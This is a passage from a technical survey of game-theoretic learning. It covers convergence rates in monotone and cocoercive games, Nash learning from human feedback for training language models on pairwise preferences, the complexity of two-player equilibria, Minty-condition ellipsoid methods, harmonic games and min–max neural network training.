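If the operator is cocoercive, plain gradient steps are enough. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Learning in Co-coercive Games* (Chandak, Tamizholi and Bambos, 2026) proves that with steps of order t^(−2/3) and no constraints, the expected squared length of F falls like (log t)/t^(1/3). Earlier last-iterate results for such games required the noise to vanish near equilibrium. Anchoring also covers these games and has a faster guaranteed rate, but plain gradient steps are the simplest rule for players to follow.

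The next table shows how many times as many rounds each guarantee requires to halve the error, ignoring logarithms. The error is the exploitability gap, the distance to equilibrium or the length of F, depending on the result. If a result bounds the square of one of these, the table uses half its exponent.

| Players observe | Game | Error of the last iterate | Rounds to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
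| Sampled payoff | zero-sum matrix game | t^(−1/4) | 16 times |
| Sampled payoff and both moves | zero-sum matrix game | t^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| Exact payoff | bilinear zero-sum, convex sets | t^(−1/4) | 16 times |
| Payoff | strongly monotone | t^(−1/4) | 16 times |
| Payoff | smooth monotone | t^(−1/8) | 256 times |
| Noisy gradient | strongly monotone | t^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| Noisy gradient | cocoercive, plain steps | t^(−1/6) | 64 times |
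| Noisy gradient | monotone, anchored | t^(−1/4) | 16 times |

When a game has many equilibria, the method also affects which one the players reach. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour, and Chandak and colleagues, use a game with costs ½x₁² + x₁x₂ and ½x₂² + x₁x₂, whose equilibria are all the points with x₁ + x₂ = 0. The fading pull towards the origin leads the players to (0, 0), the equilibrium with the smallest norm. With plain noisy gradient steps, the sum x₁ + x₂ goes to zero, but the gradient doesn't affect the difference x₁ − x₂. Noise moves this difference at random until the steps become too small to change it much, so two runs from the same starting profile can end at different equilibria.

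## Training language models on pairwise preferences as a zero-sum game

Developers who train a chatbot often show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which they prefer. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses these choices to fit a score for each answer and then trains the model to give high-scoring answers. But people may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and then no scores fit their preferences. Developers can instead treat the choices as the payoffs of a zero-sum game between two language models. This game is monotone in the probabilities of the answers, so several algorithms from earlier cases apply.

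### Preferences that no score can represent

RLHF usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer y a score r(y) and assumes that people prefer y to y′ with probability 1/(1 + e^(r(y′) − r(y))). The answer with the higher score therefore wins more than half the time. Suppose answer A beats B with probability 0.7, B beats C with probability 0.7, and C beats A with probability 0.7. The scores would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. If the data contain each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts that each answer wins every comparison with probability 0.5.

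Such a cycle can arise even if every person is consistent. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, give an example with three annotators. One ranks the answers A, B, C from best to worst, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

### The preference game

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) turns pairwise comparisons into a game. For a given prompt, each of two players chooses a policy, which assigns a probability to every possible answer, and draws an answer from it. Player 1's payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers player 1's answer, and player 2's payoff is one minus that. The payoffs sum to 1, so subtracting ½ from each makes the game zero-sum without changing either player's incentives.

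Let P be the matrix whose entry for answers y and y′ is the probability that y beats y′, minus ½. If y beats y′ with probability 0.7, then y′ beats y with probability 0.3, so P is antisymmetric. With policies π and π′, player 1 receives πᵀPπ′ and the game operator is

F(π, π′) = (−Pπ′, −Pπ).

As in matching pennies, the Jacobian of F is antisymmetric, so the game is monotone but not strongly monotone. The game is also symmetric between the players, so if π is an equilibrium strategy for one player, both can use it. Developers therefore need to train only one model, which plays against itself.

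In the cycle, let a, b and c be the probabilities that a policy gives to A, B and C. Against this policy, A wins with probability ½ + 0.2(b − c), B with ½ + 0.2(c − a), and C with ½ + 0.2(a − b). At an equilibrium none of these can exceed ½, so a ≤ b ≤ c ≤ a, and the only equilibrium is to give each answer one third of the time. This equal mixture wins half the time against any policy, whereas a policy that always answers A loses to C 70% of the time.

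### Nash learning and its penalty

In Nash learning from human feedback, Munos and colleagues first train a preference model that takes a prompt and two answers and predicts how likely people are to prefer the first answer. They then train the language model to approach an equilibrium of the game that this preference model defines. In each round, the language model and an opponent answer the same prompt, and the language model's reward is the predicted probability that people prefer its answer.

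Nash-MD trains the current model against a blend of itself and a reference model, usually the model before preference training. To form the blend, the algorithm raises each model's probability for an answer to a power, multiplies the two, and rescales the results to sum to one. Nash-MD's last iterate converges if the model is a table that stores a separate probability for every answer.

Both players also pay a penalty for leaving the reference policy μ, equal to β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from it. As in the Stratego program, the penalty makes the equilibrium unique but shifts it towards the reference. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, write the equilibrium condition in a form equivalent to

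π*(y) ∝ μ(y)·e^(w(y)/β),

where w(y) is the probability that y beats an answer drawn from π*. For two policies π₁ and π₂, the inner product in the monotonicity condition for self-play becomes β times KL(π₁, π₂) + KL(π₂, π₁). This is at least β‖π₁ − π₂‖², so the penalised game is strongly monotone.

The next table shows the penalised equilibrium of the cycle when the reference model gives A 80% of the time.

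| Penalty weight β | A | B | C | C's win rate against the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 64.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.583 | 0.076 | 0.341 | 60.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.337 | 0.297 | 0.366 | 50.8% |
| No penalty | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 50.0% |

DeepNash removed this bias by updating the reference policy, but Nash learning keeps it fixed, partly because developers want the trained model to stay close to it.

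### How fast the penalised game converges

Koriyama and Liang (June 2026) prove that a form of mirror descent converges geometrically to the penalised equilibrium. In each round, the algorithm finds the opponent policy that is the best reply to the current policy under the penalty. It then moves the current policy towards the best reply to that opponent, with an extra penalty for moving far in one round. With step size η, the divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is multiplied by at most 1/(1 + η) each round.

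The permitted step depends on how cyclic the preferences are. Let c be the largest error in the best approximation of P/β by a function of one answer plus a function of the other. Any step up to 1/c² works. In the cycle, c is 0.2/β, so the divergence is guaranteed to fall by at least 20% per round for β = 0.1, but only by at least 0.25% for β = 0.01.

If A instead beat C with probability 0.9, the entries of P would be exact differences of the scores 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Then c would be zero, and the method could reach the equilibrium in one round. Earlier guarantees did not reflect this faster convergence because they depended on the largest entry of P, which is bigger here than in the cycle. Using the longest permitted step requires estimating c. The update also requires sampling from a blend of two policies, which is difficult for language models.

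### Convergence without a penalty

*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that optimistic multiplicative weights, the rule from the section on hard instances, needs no penalty if some equilibrium gives every answer positive probability. Its last iterate then converges geometrically to an equilibrium of the original game. If there are several equilibria, play from a uniform start converges to the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability most evenly. The step size η must be below 1/(2L), where L is the largest entry of P. In the cycle, this permits any η below 2.5, and with η = 2 the distance to the equal mixture shrinks by about 3% per round once play is close to it.

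Geometric convergence starts only after a burn-in period, because play can stay near the boundary of the strategy space for a long time, as in the earlier 2×2 game. Chen and colleagues show that, near the boundary, the tiny probabilities of neglected answers grow exponentially. This lets them bound the burn-in by a polynomial in 1/ε, where ε is the smallest probability in the limiting equilibrium. The later convergence rate is of order ε³. Earlier bounds were exponential in 1/ε.

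The condition on the equilibrium is restrictive for language models. If an equilibrium gives every answer positive probability, every answer must tie with it exactly, including the worst one. The condition fails in the cycle example if we add a nonsense answer that loses to A, B and C. Even when the condition holds, ε is at most one over the number of possible answers. That number is enormous for a language model, so the bound is of little use for estimating training time.

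Chen and colleagues tested the optimistic method on random preference matrices, using a table for 10 answers and a small neural network for 100. With the table, the method's exploitability gap fell geometrically, while the gaps of penalised methods levelled off at a value that depended on β. The optimistic method also did best with the network. Chen and colleagues lacked the computing resources to test it on language models.

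### Experiments on language models

Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise text. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a model trained with one version of their method won 59.8% of comparisons against the same model trained by RLHF.

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent experiment, which tests direct Nash optimisation (DNO) in runs from 2024. In each of three rounds, the model writes five answers per prompt, and GPT-4o rates them along with its own answer. The model then trains on pairs with clearly different ratings, raising the probability of the higher-rated answer relative to the lower-rated one. The main baseline, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the same training loss on a fixed set of older answers.

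*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two game-based methods on Llama 3 8B. INPO, from *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024), trains the model to improve its win rate against its current version while staying close to both that version and the reference model. DENPO, which the 2026 paper introduces, adds a search for opponents that expose the model's weaknesses. The baseline, XPO, assumes that scores determine preferences.

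| Model | Test | Before training | Score-based baseline | Game-based method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | against GPT-4o | 31.7% | DPO 37.0% | DNO 45.3% |
| Mistral 7B | against GPT-4o | 6.8% | DPO 7.1% | DNO 18.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4 Turbo | 28.6% | XPO 40.8% | INPO 45.8%, DENPO 47.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Arena-Hard, against GPT-4 | 36.4% | XPO 45.3% | INPO 50.8%, DENPO 55.1% |

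The win rates in all rows except the last are adjusted for answer length. Nan and colleagues average their results over three training runs and report DENPO at its best setting, which uses steps eight times as long as the default and a weaker penalty. At that setting, INPO scored 26.8% on AlpacaEval 2, below the untrained model.

Tsai and colleagues trained each configuration only once, and GPT-4o was the teacher, the judge and one of the opponents. They cite evidence that judges favour students trained on data from a related model. Answers grew longer during training, from 1,375 to 7,506 characters on average for Mistral. The length adjustment may not fully correct for this, and AlpacaEval scores can be inflated in other ways. In a test they cite, a program that always returned the same specially crafted text scored 86.5%.

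It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the game formulation. DNO trained on fresh answers and on GPT-4o's answers, while DPO used neither. In separate runs, removing GPT-4o's answers lowered the win rate by several points. Both experiments also derived their training preferences from scores. GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 to 6 in one, and Nan and colleagues used a reward model in the other. Scores cannot produce a cycle among the answers to a prompt, so neither experiment tests the methods on the cyclic preferences that motivated them.

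### From a table to a network

The convergence theorems assume that the algorithm can adjust the probability of each answer separately. Training a language model instead adjusts its weights, and a change that improves the answer to one prompt also alters the answers to others. The game is also generally not monotone in the weights. Suppose there are only two answers, A beats B with probability 0.7, and player 1 chooses A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is a single weight. The gradient of player 1's loss in θ is −0.2p(1 − p), which is −0.05 at θ = 0 and about −0.0035 at θ = −4. Between these two points, the change in the gradient times the change in θ is about −0.19, whereas monotonicity requires this product to be nonnegative.

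Tsai and colleagues state that the guarantees for the exact DNO algorithm do not apply to its practical version. The exact algorithm computes every answer's win rate and returns a mixture of all its policies, while the practical one rates a few samples and keeps a single model.

When preferences are estimated from samples, a model learns nothing about answers it never produces. Nan and colleagues construct a game in which the number of samples INPO needs grows exponentially in 1/β. For β = 0.01, their bound implies that the gap is still large after 1.8 billion samples with at least 90% probability. A theoretical version of their method avoids this exponential growth by choosing opponents that reveal poorly explored answers, but DENPO uses a simpler substitute for this way of choosing opponents.

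Errors in estimating P also move the equilibrium. Koriyama and Liang prove that the penalised equilibrium moves by at most a constant times the error in P/β, so the same error in P can move it further when the penalty is weaker. Without a penalty, even a small error can make the equilibrium jump. If A beats B with probability 0.51 but the estimate is 0.49, the computed equilibrium always gives B, while the true one always gives A.

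### Is equilibrium the right target?

The main argument for equilibrium is that an unpenalised equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. Such a policy exists for all preferences over finitely many answers, even cyclic ones. Munos and colleagues also argue that the equilibrium reflects the diversity of people's views. In their example, three groups each have a firm opinion about one pair of answers and are indifferent about the other pairs, and together these opinions form a cycle. If the groups make up 32.3%, 33.8% and 33.8% of the population, the equilibrium gives the three answers almost equally often. A model that only maximises the score always gives the highest-scoring answer, and a slight change in the group sizes can make it switch completely to another. But in practice RLHF also penalises departures from a reference model, which prevents such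 jumps when scores are nearly equal.

This diversity also depends on the cycle. If one answer beats each of the others with probability 0.51, the unpenalised equilibrium always gives that answer, however strongly the other 49% dislike it. Horwitz and colleagues object that an average win rate hides rare but serious failures. They replace it with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes. The game remains monotone if this change is small relative to β. In their safety experiments, a model won a comparison only if its answer was both preferred and safer. On the worst eighth of randomly chosen prompts, their best model won 37.1% of comparisons, compared with 27.1% for the version trained on the average win rate, though the results varied widely.

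Koriyama and Liang question whether a chatbot should prepare for the worst possible opponent, since its users are not opponents. In their example with three annotators, someone who keeps requesting answers from the equilibrium policy needs three attempts on average to get their favourite. If each new answer is instead the one most people prefer to the previous answer, the average is two.

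## General two-player games: where monotonicity fails and what can still be computed

Most finite two-player games are not monotone. A short test on the payoff matrices shows whether a game is monotone, and monotone games are zero-sum up to terms that don't affect either player's choices. Computing an equilibrium of a non-monotone game is hard in general, but some non-monotone games satisfy the weaker Minty condition, which is enough for an efficient algorithm.

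### A test on the sum of the payoff matrices

Let A and B hold the payoffs of players 1 and 2. If player 1 uses the mixed strategy x and player 2 uses y, they earn xᵀAy and xᵀBy. Costs are payoffs with the opposite sign, so the game operator is

F(x, y) = (−Ay, −Bᵀx).

Take two profiles whose strategies differ by dx and dy. The inner product in the definition of monotonicity is then

−dxᵀA dy − dyᵀBᵀdx = −dxᵀ(A + B)dy.

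The entries of dx sum to zero, and so do those of dy, because probabilities sum to one. Exchanging player 2's strategies between the two profiles turns dy into −dy and reverses the sign of the expression, so in a monotone game the expression must be zero for every dx and dy.

Let C = A + B. Let dx move all probability from row 1 to row i, and let dy move it from column 1 to column j. The expression is zero only if Cᵢⱼ = Cᵢ₁ + C₁ⱼ − C₁₁, so every entry of C is the sum of a row term and a column term, aᵢ + bⱼ. Conversely, any C of this form makes the expression zero, because the entries of dx sum to zero and so do those of dy.

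Subtracting bⱼ from player 1's payoffs and aᵢ from player 2's turns such a game into a zero-sum game. Each subtracted amount depends only on the other player's action, so neither player's preferences between their own actions change. *Two-Person Additively-Separable Sum Games* (Lahiri, 2025) describes the same class as zero-sum games in which each player also receives an amount that depends only on their own action. Isaacson and Millham studied a special case in 1980, in which A + B has constant rows. *Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games* (2019) recounts their result that such a game has the same equilibrium strategies as the zero-sum game with payoffs A and −A.

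The following game fails the test. Two colleagues want to meet, but player 1 prefers the café and player 2 the park. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2: café | Player 2: park |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: café | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: park | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Here A + B has 3 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. If the players change their probabilities of going to the café by s and t, the monotonicity expression is −6st, which is negative whenever both probabilities rise or both fall. The game has three isolated equilibria: both go to the café, both go to the park, or each goes to their own favourite place with probability 2/3.

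### What weights and networks add

Rosen's weights widen the class a little. With positive weights r₁ and r₂, the matrix r₁A + r₂B has to be a row term plus a column term. For example, if B = −2A, the unweighted test usually fails, but r₁ = 2 and r₂ = 1 make the weighted sum zero.

In a 2×2 game, the part of A that is not a row term plus a column term is determined by one number, α = A₁₁ − A₁₂ − A₂₁ + A₂₂. Let β be the same combination for B. Suitable weights exist exactly when α and β have opposite signs or are both zero. In the meeting game both are 3, so no suitable weights exist. If all eight payoffs are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, a 2×2 game has suitable weights with probability 1/2. In any larger game, this part of A has at least two dimensions, and suitable weights require the corresponding part of B to be a negative multiple of it, which has probability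 zero.

Games that pass the weighted test belong to a class that Moulin and Vial named strategically zero-sum in 1978. According to *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016), they also showed that every such game has an equilibrium at least as good for both players as any other equilibrium. *A Manifold of Polynomial Time Solvable Bimatrix Games* (2019) states that their characterisation leads to an algorithm that recognises an m×n game of this kind and finds an equivalent zero-sum game in O(m³n³) time.

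The test extends to networks of two-player games like those in the section on matching pennies, where each player uses one mixed strategy against all neighbours. The monotonicity expression is a sum over the links. If only two neighbours change their strategies, only their link contributes, so every link must pass the test on its own. Networks of zero-sum games pass. So does any network in which the payoffs of all players together always add up to zero, because when only two neighbours change their strategies, the interaction of the two changes must cancel on their link. Player weights are less flexible in a network than in a single game, because each player must use the same weight on all their links.

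### What PPAD-hardness means

Christos Papadimitriou defined the complexity class PPAD in 1994 through a search problem on a directed graph. Every node has at most one incoming and one outgoing edge, so the graph consists of separate paths and cycles. The graph may have 2ⁿ nodes, but a small program computes the neighbours of any given node. Given one end of a path, the task is to find another end. Another end always exists, but following the path to it may take about 2ⁿ steps. PPAD contains all search problems that translate efficiently into this one. A problem is PPAD-hard if every problem in PPAD translates efficiently into it, and PPAD-complete if it also belongs to PPAD.

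Computing a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) notes that this holds even for approximate equilibria whose error shrinks like an inverse power of the number of actions n. A method with error at most p(n)/√T after T rounds, for some polynomial p, would reach this precision in polynomially many rounds, so the guarantees for monotone games cannot extend to all two-player games unless every PPAD problem can be solved in polynomial time.

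Approximate equilibria of two-player games are easier to compute when the error ε is fixed. Suppose both players have N actions and payoffs between 0 and 1. Draw about (log N)/ε² actions at random from each player's equilibrium strategy, and have each player choose uniformly from their draws. With positive probability, no action's payoff changes by more than order ε, so some profile of this form is an approximate equilibrium. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta therefore search through all such profiles, which takes about N^((log N)/ε²) time. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, used GPT-5.6 Sol to show that this exponent is essentially optimal if two conjectures about PPAD are true.

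Finding an approximate equilibrium in a network game with many players remains hard at a small fixed error. Suppose each player has two actions and a total payoff between 0 and 1. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for error 0.191, while an earlier result shows that the problem is PPAD-hard for any fixed error below about 0.088. The complexity between these values is open.

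The hardness result concerns the worst case and assumes that some PPAD problems need more than polynomial time. This assumption is unproven, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. Many games that fail the test on A + B are easy to solve. For example, if A = B, the cell with the largest payoff is an equilibrium.

The shape of the strategy set also matters. *On the Role of Geometry in Solving Variational Inequalities* (Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan, 2026) studies affine operators F(x) = Mx + b on balls. On the Euclidean ball, a solution either has F(x) = 0 or lies on the sphere with F(x) = −λx for some λ > 0. For a fixed λ this is a linear system, and bisection finds a suitable λ in polynomial time, even if F is not monotone. On a ball defined by a p-norm with p ≠ 2, the problem is PPAD-complete. For such p strictly between 1 and infinity, the boundary condition contains the nonlinear term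 λ|xᵢ|^(p−2)xᵢ, which can encode logical circuits. The Euclidean result doesn't apply to two-player games, because a single ball is not a product of two strategy sets.

### One point instead of all pairs

Monotonicity restricts F at every pair of profiles. The Minty condition requires only one profile z* with ⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ ≥ 0 for every z, and when F is continuous, such a profile is always an equilibrium. In a finite two-player game, the inner product is linear in each player's strategy, so it is enough to check pure profiles. The condition for z* = (x*, y*) becomes

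(x*ᵀA)ⱼ + (By*)ᵢ ≥ Aᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ for every row i and column j.

The left-hand side is the sum of the payoff one player would get by switching alone to x* and the payoff the other would get by switching alone to y*. These inequalities are linear in x* and y*, so a linear program can decide whether a solution exists.

The prisoner's dilemma satisfies the Minty condition but is not monotone. Suppose each player gets 3 from mutual cooperation and 1 from mutual defection, while a defector facing a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Then α = β = −1, so no weights make the game monotone. But if the players cooperate with probabilities p and q, the Minty expression for mutual defection is p + q + 2pq, which is never negative. The meeting game fails the Minty condition because no candidate solution satisfies the inequalities at both the café cell and the park cell. The first holds only if both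 players always choose the café in the candidate solution, and the second only if both always choose the park.

The proof of Korpelevich's inequality for the extragradient method uses monotonicity only to get Minty's inequality at z*. The inequality therefore still holds under the Minty condition, and it implies that the trial steps shrink to zero and that every limit point is an equilibrium. The last part of the convergence proof fails, because the limit point may not satisfy Minty's inequality. Reaching error ε takes at most on the order of 1/ε² rounds.

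Averaging can fail even when a Minty solution exists. Anagnostides and colleagues consider the operator F(x, y) = (2 + y)(−y, x) on the square [−1, 1]², whose only Minty solution is the origin. In continuous time, a point that moves in the direction −F circles the origin, quickly where y is high and slowly where y is low. If the point starts at distance 1 from the origin, its average position over time therefore tends to about (0, −0.27). This limit does not solve the variational inequality, because it lies inside the square and F is not zero there.

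### An ellipsoid method with a trial step

The algorithm of Anagnostides and colleagues runs in time polynomial in the dimension d and in log(1/ε). It searches for Minty solutions, because they form a convex set, but stops as soon as it finds an approximate solution of the variational inequality. Suppose X contains the unit ball around the origin and lies inside a ball of radius R, F has Lipschitz constant L, and ‖F‖ is at most G. The first ellipsoid is the ball of radius R. Each round then goes as follows.

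1. Let a be the centre of the current ellipsoid. If a is outside X, choose a plane through a that has X on one side, keep that side, and go to step 5.
2. If a is in X, minimise ⟨F(a), y⟩ over y in X. If the minimum is at least ⟨F(a), a⟩ − ε, return a.
3. Otherwise take the trial step ã = Π(a − F(a)/(2L)) and evaluate F(ã).
4. Keep only the half of the ellipsoid where ⟨F(ã), x − a⟩ ≤ 0.
5. Enclose the remaining half in a new ellipsoid, whose volume is smaller by a factor of at least e^(1/(5d)).

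No cut ever removes a Minty solution x*. Splitting a − x* at the trial point gives

⟨F(ã), a − x*⟩ = ⟨F(ã), ã − x*⟩ + ⟨F(ã), a − ã⟩ ≥ ⟨F(a), a − ã⟩ − L‖a − ã‖² ≥ L‖a − ã‖².

The first inequality uses Minty's inequality at ã and the Lipschitz condition. The second uses the projection rule, which implies ⟨F(a), a − ã⟩ ≥ 2L‖a − ã‖². If a is not an ε-solution, the trial step has length at least ε/(G + 4RL). Every Minty solution therefore satisfies the cut with a margin of at least γ = ε²L/(G + 4RL)².

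The method needs this margin because the Minty solutions may form a single point, which has no volume. A shrinking ellipsoid would then not by itself contradict their existence. With the margin, the ellipsoid must always contain a ball of radius γ/(16RG). The ellipsoid's volume falls by at least a fixed factor per round, so the search must end before the ellipsoid becomes too small to contain that ball. Halving ε adds about 7d² rounds, whereas it quadruples the extragradient bound.

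Without the trial step, the natural cut would use F(a). In matching pennies, F(a) is perpendicular to the line from a to the equilibrium, so this cut passes through the equilibrium and leaves no margin. Anagnostides and colleagues ran the plain ellipsoid method for 1,293 rounds against an adversary that chose the values of F on a square. The ellipse became thinner than 10⁻²¹⁸, yet no centre came close to solving the variational inequality. Continuing in a lower-dimensional space once the ellipsoid becomes thin, a standard remedy, doesn't help here because F may be perpendicular to that space and give no direction for a cut.

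*Resolvent Ellipsoid for Minty Set Inclusions* (Soleymani, Farina and Jaillet, 2026) replaces the trial step with the implicit step a⁺ = Π(a − ηF(a⁺)) and makes the cut perpendicular to a − a⁺. The margin is then ‖a − a⁺‖. The method takes on the order of d² log(R²/(ηε)) rounds, and the proof requires no Lipschitz constant. But each round requires solving an implicit equation, which may be difficult if F is not monotone.

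The algorithm can be run without first checking whether the Minty condition holds. Linear programming can check the condition for a finite game given as a complete payoff table. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that deciding whether it holds is coNP-complete for two-player games on general polytopes and for many-player games with a compact description. If the condition fails, there is a short proof that it does, but no efficient method can decide every case unless P = NP. In the games they use to prove coNP-hardness, only one player's payoff varies, and the Minty condition holds exactly when that player has a dominant strategy.

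Finding a Minty solution can also be much harder than finding an equilibrium. Suppose a function on the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ is flat except for a dip around one unknown corner. The bottom of the dip is the Minty solution, but every flat point solves the variational inequality. An algorithm may need about 2ᵈ evaluations to find the dip.

### A Nash equilibrium or a strict coarse correlated equilibrium

If the Minty condition fails, the algorithm can still produce a useful outcome, a strict coarse correlated equilibrium. Suppose a mediator draws a profile of actions from a known distribution. Before learning anything about the draw, each player either agrees to follow it or commits to a fixed action. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player gains on average by committing, and it is δ-strict if committing would lower every player's average payoff by at least δ. In the meeting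 game, a coin toss can send both players to the café or both to the park. Each earns 1.5 on average, while committing to a favourite place yields 1, so the coin toss is ½-strict.

When all players have low regret, the distribution of their past play is close to a coarse correlated equilibrium. Players can therefore reach one efficiently in every finite game. In zero-sum games such as matching pennies, their average strategies then approach a Nash equilibrium, but in other games a coarse correlated equilibrium can be a very weak solution. Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite one in which players use only strictly dominated actions, which no player would choose in a Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is never strict, because a player can commit to their own equilibrium strategy without lowering their payoff.

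Strict equilibria are the counterpart of Minty solutions. Suppose the ellipsoid becomes too small without any centre passing the test. Then every x in X violates Minty's inequality by at least γ/2 at one of the trial points. By the minimax theorem, a single weighting of the trial points makes the average violation at least γ/2 for every x. In a game with convex costs, this weighting is a distribution over profiles for which the players' losses from committing add up to at least γ/2. One player may still gain from committing, because the bound applies only to the sum.

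For two players, Anagnostides and colleagues remove this weakness. In polynomial time, their method returns either an ε-Nash equilibrium or a coarse correlated equilibrium that is strict for both players by an amount of order ε⁶. It treats Rosen-style weights on the two players as additional unknowns. When player 2's weight is close to zero, the Lipschitz constant becomes too large for the usual trial step, so the method instead replaces player 2's strategy with a best reply to player 1's. If the resulting profile is not an approximate equilibrium, player 1 can improve, and a small step in that direction provides the next cut.

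For a finite game given by two matrices, a linear program that maximises the strictness of a coarse correlated equilibrium leads to the same alternative. If the maximum is zero, duality gives nonnegative player weights, not both zero, and a profile (x*, y*) that satisfies the weighted Minty inequality. If both weights are positive, this profile is an equilibrium. If player 2's weight is zero, x* is a best reply to every strategy of player 2, so x* and any best reply to it form an equilibrium. Two-player games in which equilibria are hard to find must therefore have strict coarse correlated equilibria.

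The result doesn't extend to three players. If we add a third player whose payoff is always zero to a two-player game, committing never lowers that player's payoff, so no strict coarse correlated equilibrium exists. The algorithm would then have to find a Nash equilibrium of the original game, which is PPAD-hard.

### Harmonic games

Candogan and co-authors showed in 2011 that every finite game splits into a potential game, where interests align, and a harmonic game, where they conflict. In the more general definition now in use, a game is harmonic if its actions have positive weights that balance all unilateral changes. At every pure profile, the weighted sum of the cost changes from all players' possible switches must be zero. Equivalently, there are positive player weights mᵢ and a profile x* with positive probability on every action such that

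Σ mᵢ⟨Fᵢ(x), xᵢ − xᵢ*⟩ = 0 for every x.

This is Minty's inequality with player weights, and it holds with equality everywhere.

With two players, harmonic games add nothing to the earlier class. The equality forces m₁A + m₂B to be a row term plus a column term, so the game is monotone after weighting. With more players, harmonic games need not be monotone. In the next example, four players have leanings x₁ to x₄ between −1 and 1, as in matching pennies, and pay

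J₁ = x₁x₂(1 + ½x₃), J₂ = −x₁x₂(1 − ½x₃),

J₃ = x₃x₄ − x₁x₂x₃, J₄ = −x₃x₄.

Players 1 and 2 play matching pennies, as do players 3 and 4, but player 3's mixed strategy also changes the stakes for players 1 and 2. The sum of xᵢFᵢ(x) is always zero, so the game is harmonic with x* at the origin, which is also its only equilibrium. To make the game monotone, weights w₁ and w₂ would have to satisfy w₁(1 + ½x₃) = w₂(1 − ½x₃) for every x₃, which is impossible.

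*Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat et al., 2026) proves that optimistic multiplicative weights and several related methods converge geometrically in such games. After t rounds, the divergence of the current strategies from their limit is at most a constant times e^(−γη²t), where η is the step size and this γ depends on the game and the starting point. Versions with a trial step have the same guarantee. The game may have several equilibria, and the limit is the balanced profile x* nearest to the starting point in a weighted divergence.

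The mechanism is the same as in matching pennies, except that the weighted divergence from x* replaces the distance. The equality keeps this divergence constant in continuous time, and optimistic steps reduce it because they approximate implicit steps. For harmonic networks, Lazarsfeld and colleagues also prove that the plain methods move away from equilibrium at a geometric rate until play is near the edge of the strategy space.

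The theorem guarantees only tiny progress per round, because the step size η can be at most 1/880, which makes η² about a millionth. It also requires the equilibria that play can reach to be nondegenerate, meaning that a certain Jacobian is invertible there. This condition holds in all harmonic networks and in the four-player game. It fails in a three-player game with costs xyz, xyz and −2xyz, where any profile with two leanings at zero is an equilibrium. These equilibria form three crossing lines, so the set is not convex.

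Given a complete payoff table, a linear program finds the player weights and the balanced equilibrium directly, but with many players the table would be too large. Anagnostides and colleagues instead treat the unknown weights as variables in their ellipsoid method, which gives the first polynomial-time algorithm for harmonic games with compact descriptions.

### Min–max training of neural networks

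A generative adversarial network trains a generator with parameters θ to minimise f(θ, φ) and a discriminator with parameters φ to maximise it. Since f is usually neither convex in θ nor concave in φ, a solution of the variational inequality is only a stationary point, at which neither network can improve to first order.

Even stationary points are hard to find. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) proves that finding them is PPAD-hard when each variable has its own interval. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) extends this to quadratic functions in which each variable appears in at most three terms. Networks of games between two teams are therefore hard too, even if the teams' payoffs sum to zero. Teammates share a payoff, so a link between them is a coordination game and generally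 fails the test on A + B.

Both of these results assume that PPAD problems are hard. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026) proves, without this assumption, that any algorithm that uses only values and gradients of f needs a number of queries exponential in 1/ε or in the dimension. In nonconvex minimisation, by contrast, gradient descent finds an approximate stationary point in polynomially many steps.

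The Minty condition is implausible for these networks because it would imply that a generator whose hidden units within each layer are all identical is as good as any other. Reordering the hidden units in a layer of the generator leaves its output unchanged, so it turns one Minty solution into another. Minty solutions form a convex set, so averaging a solution over all reorderings gives another solution, in which all hidden units of a layer are identical. In a zero-sum game, any Minty solution is also a true equilibrium, even if the costs are not convex, because each player's cost never falls along a straight line away from it.

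A weaker condition avoids this problem. Diakonikolas, Daskalakis and Jordan proposed it in 2021 for problems without constraints. In the form that *New Classes of Non-monotone Variational Inequality Problems Solvable via Proximal Gradient* (2025) uses, some solution z* has to satisfy

⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ ≥ −(ρ/2)‖F(z)‖² for every z.

An average of several such solutions need not be a solution, so the argument about hidden units no longer applies. The implicit step z′ = z − ηF(z′) now gives

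‖z′ − z*‖² ≤ ‖z − z*‖² − η(η − ρ)‖F(z′)‖²,

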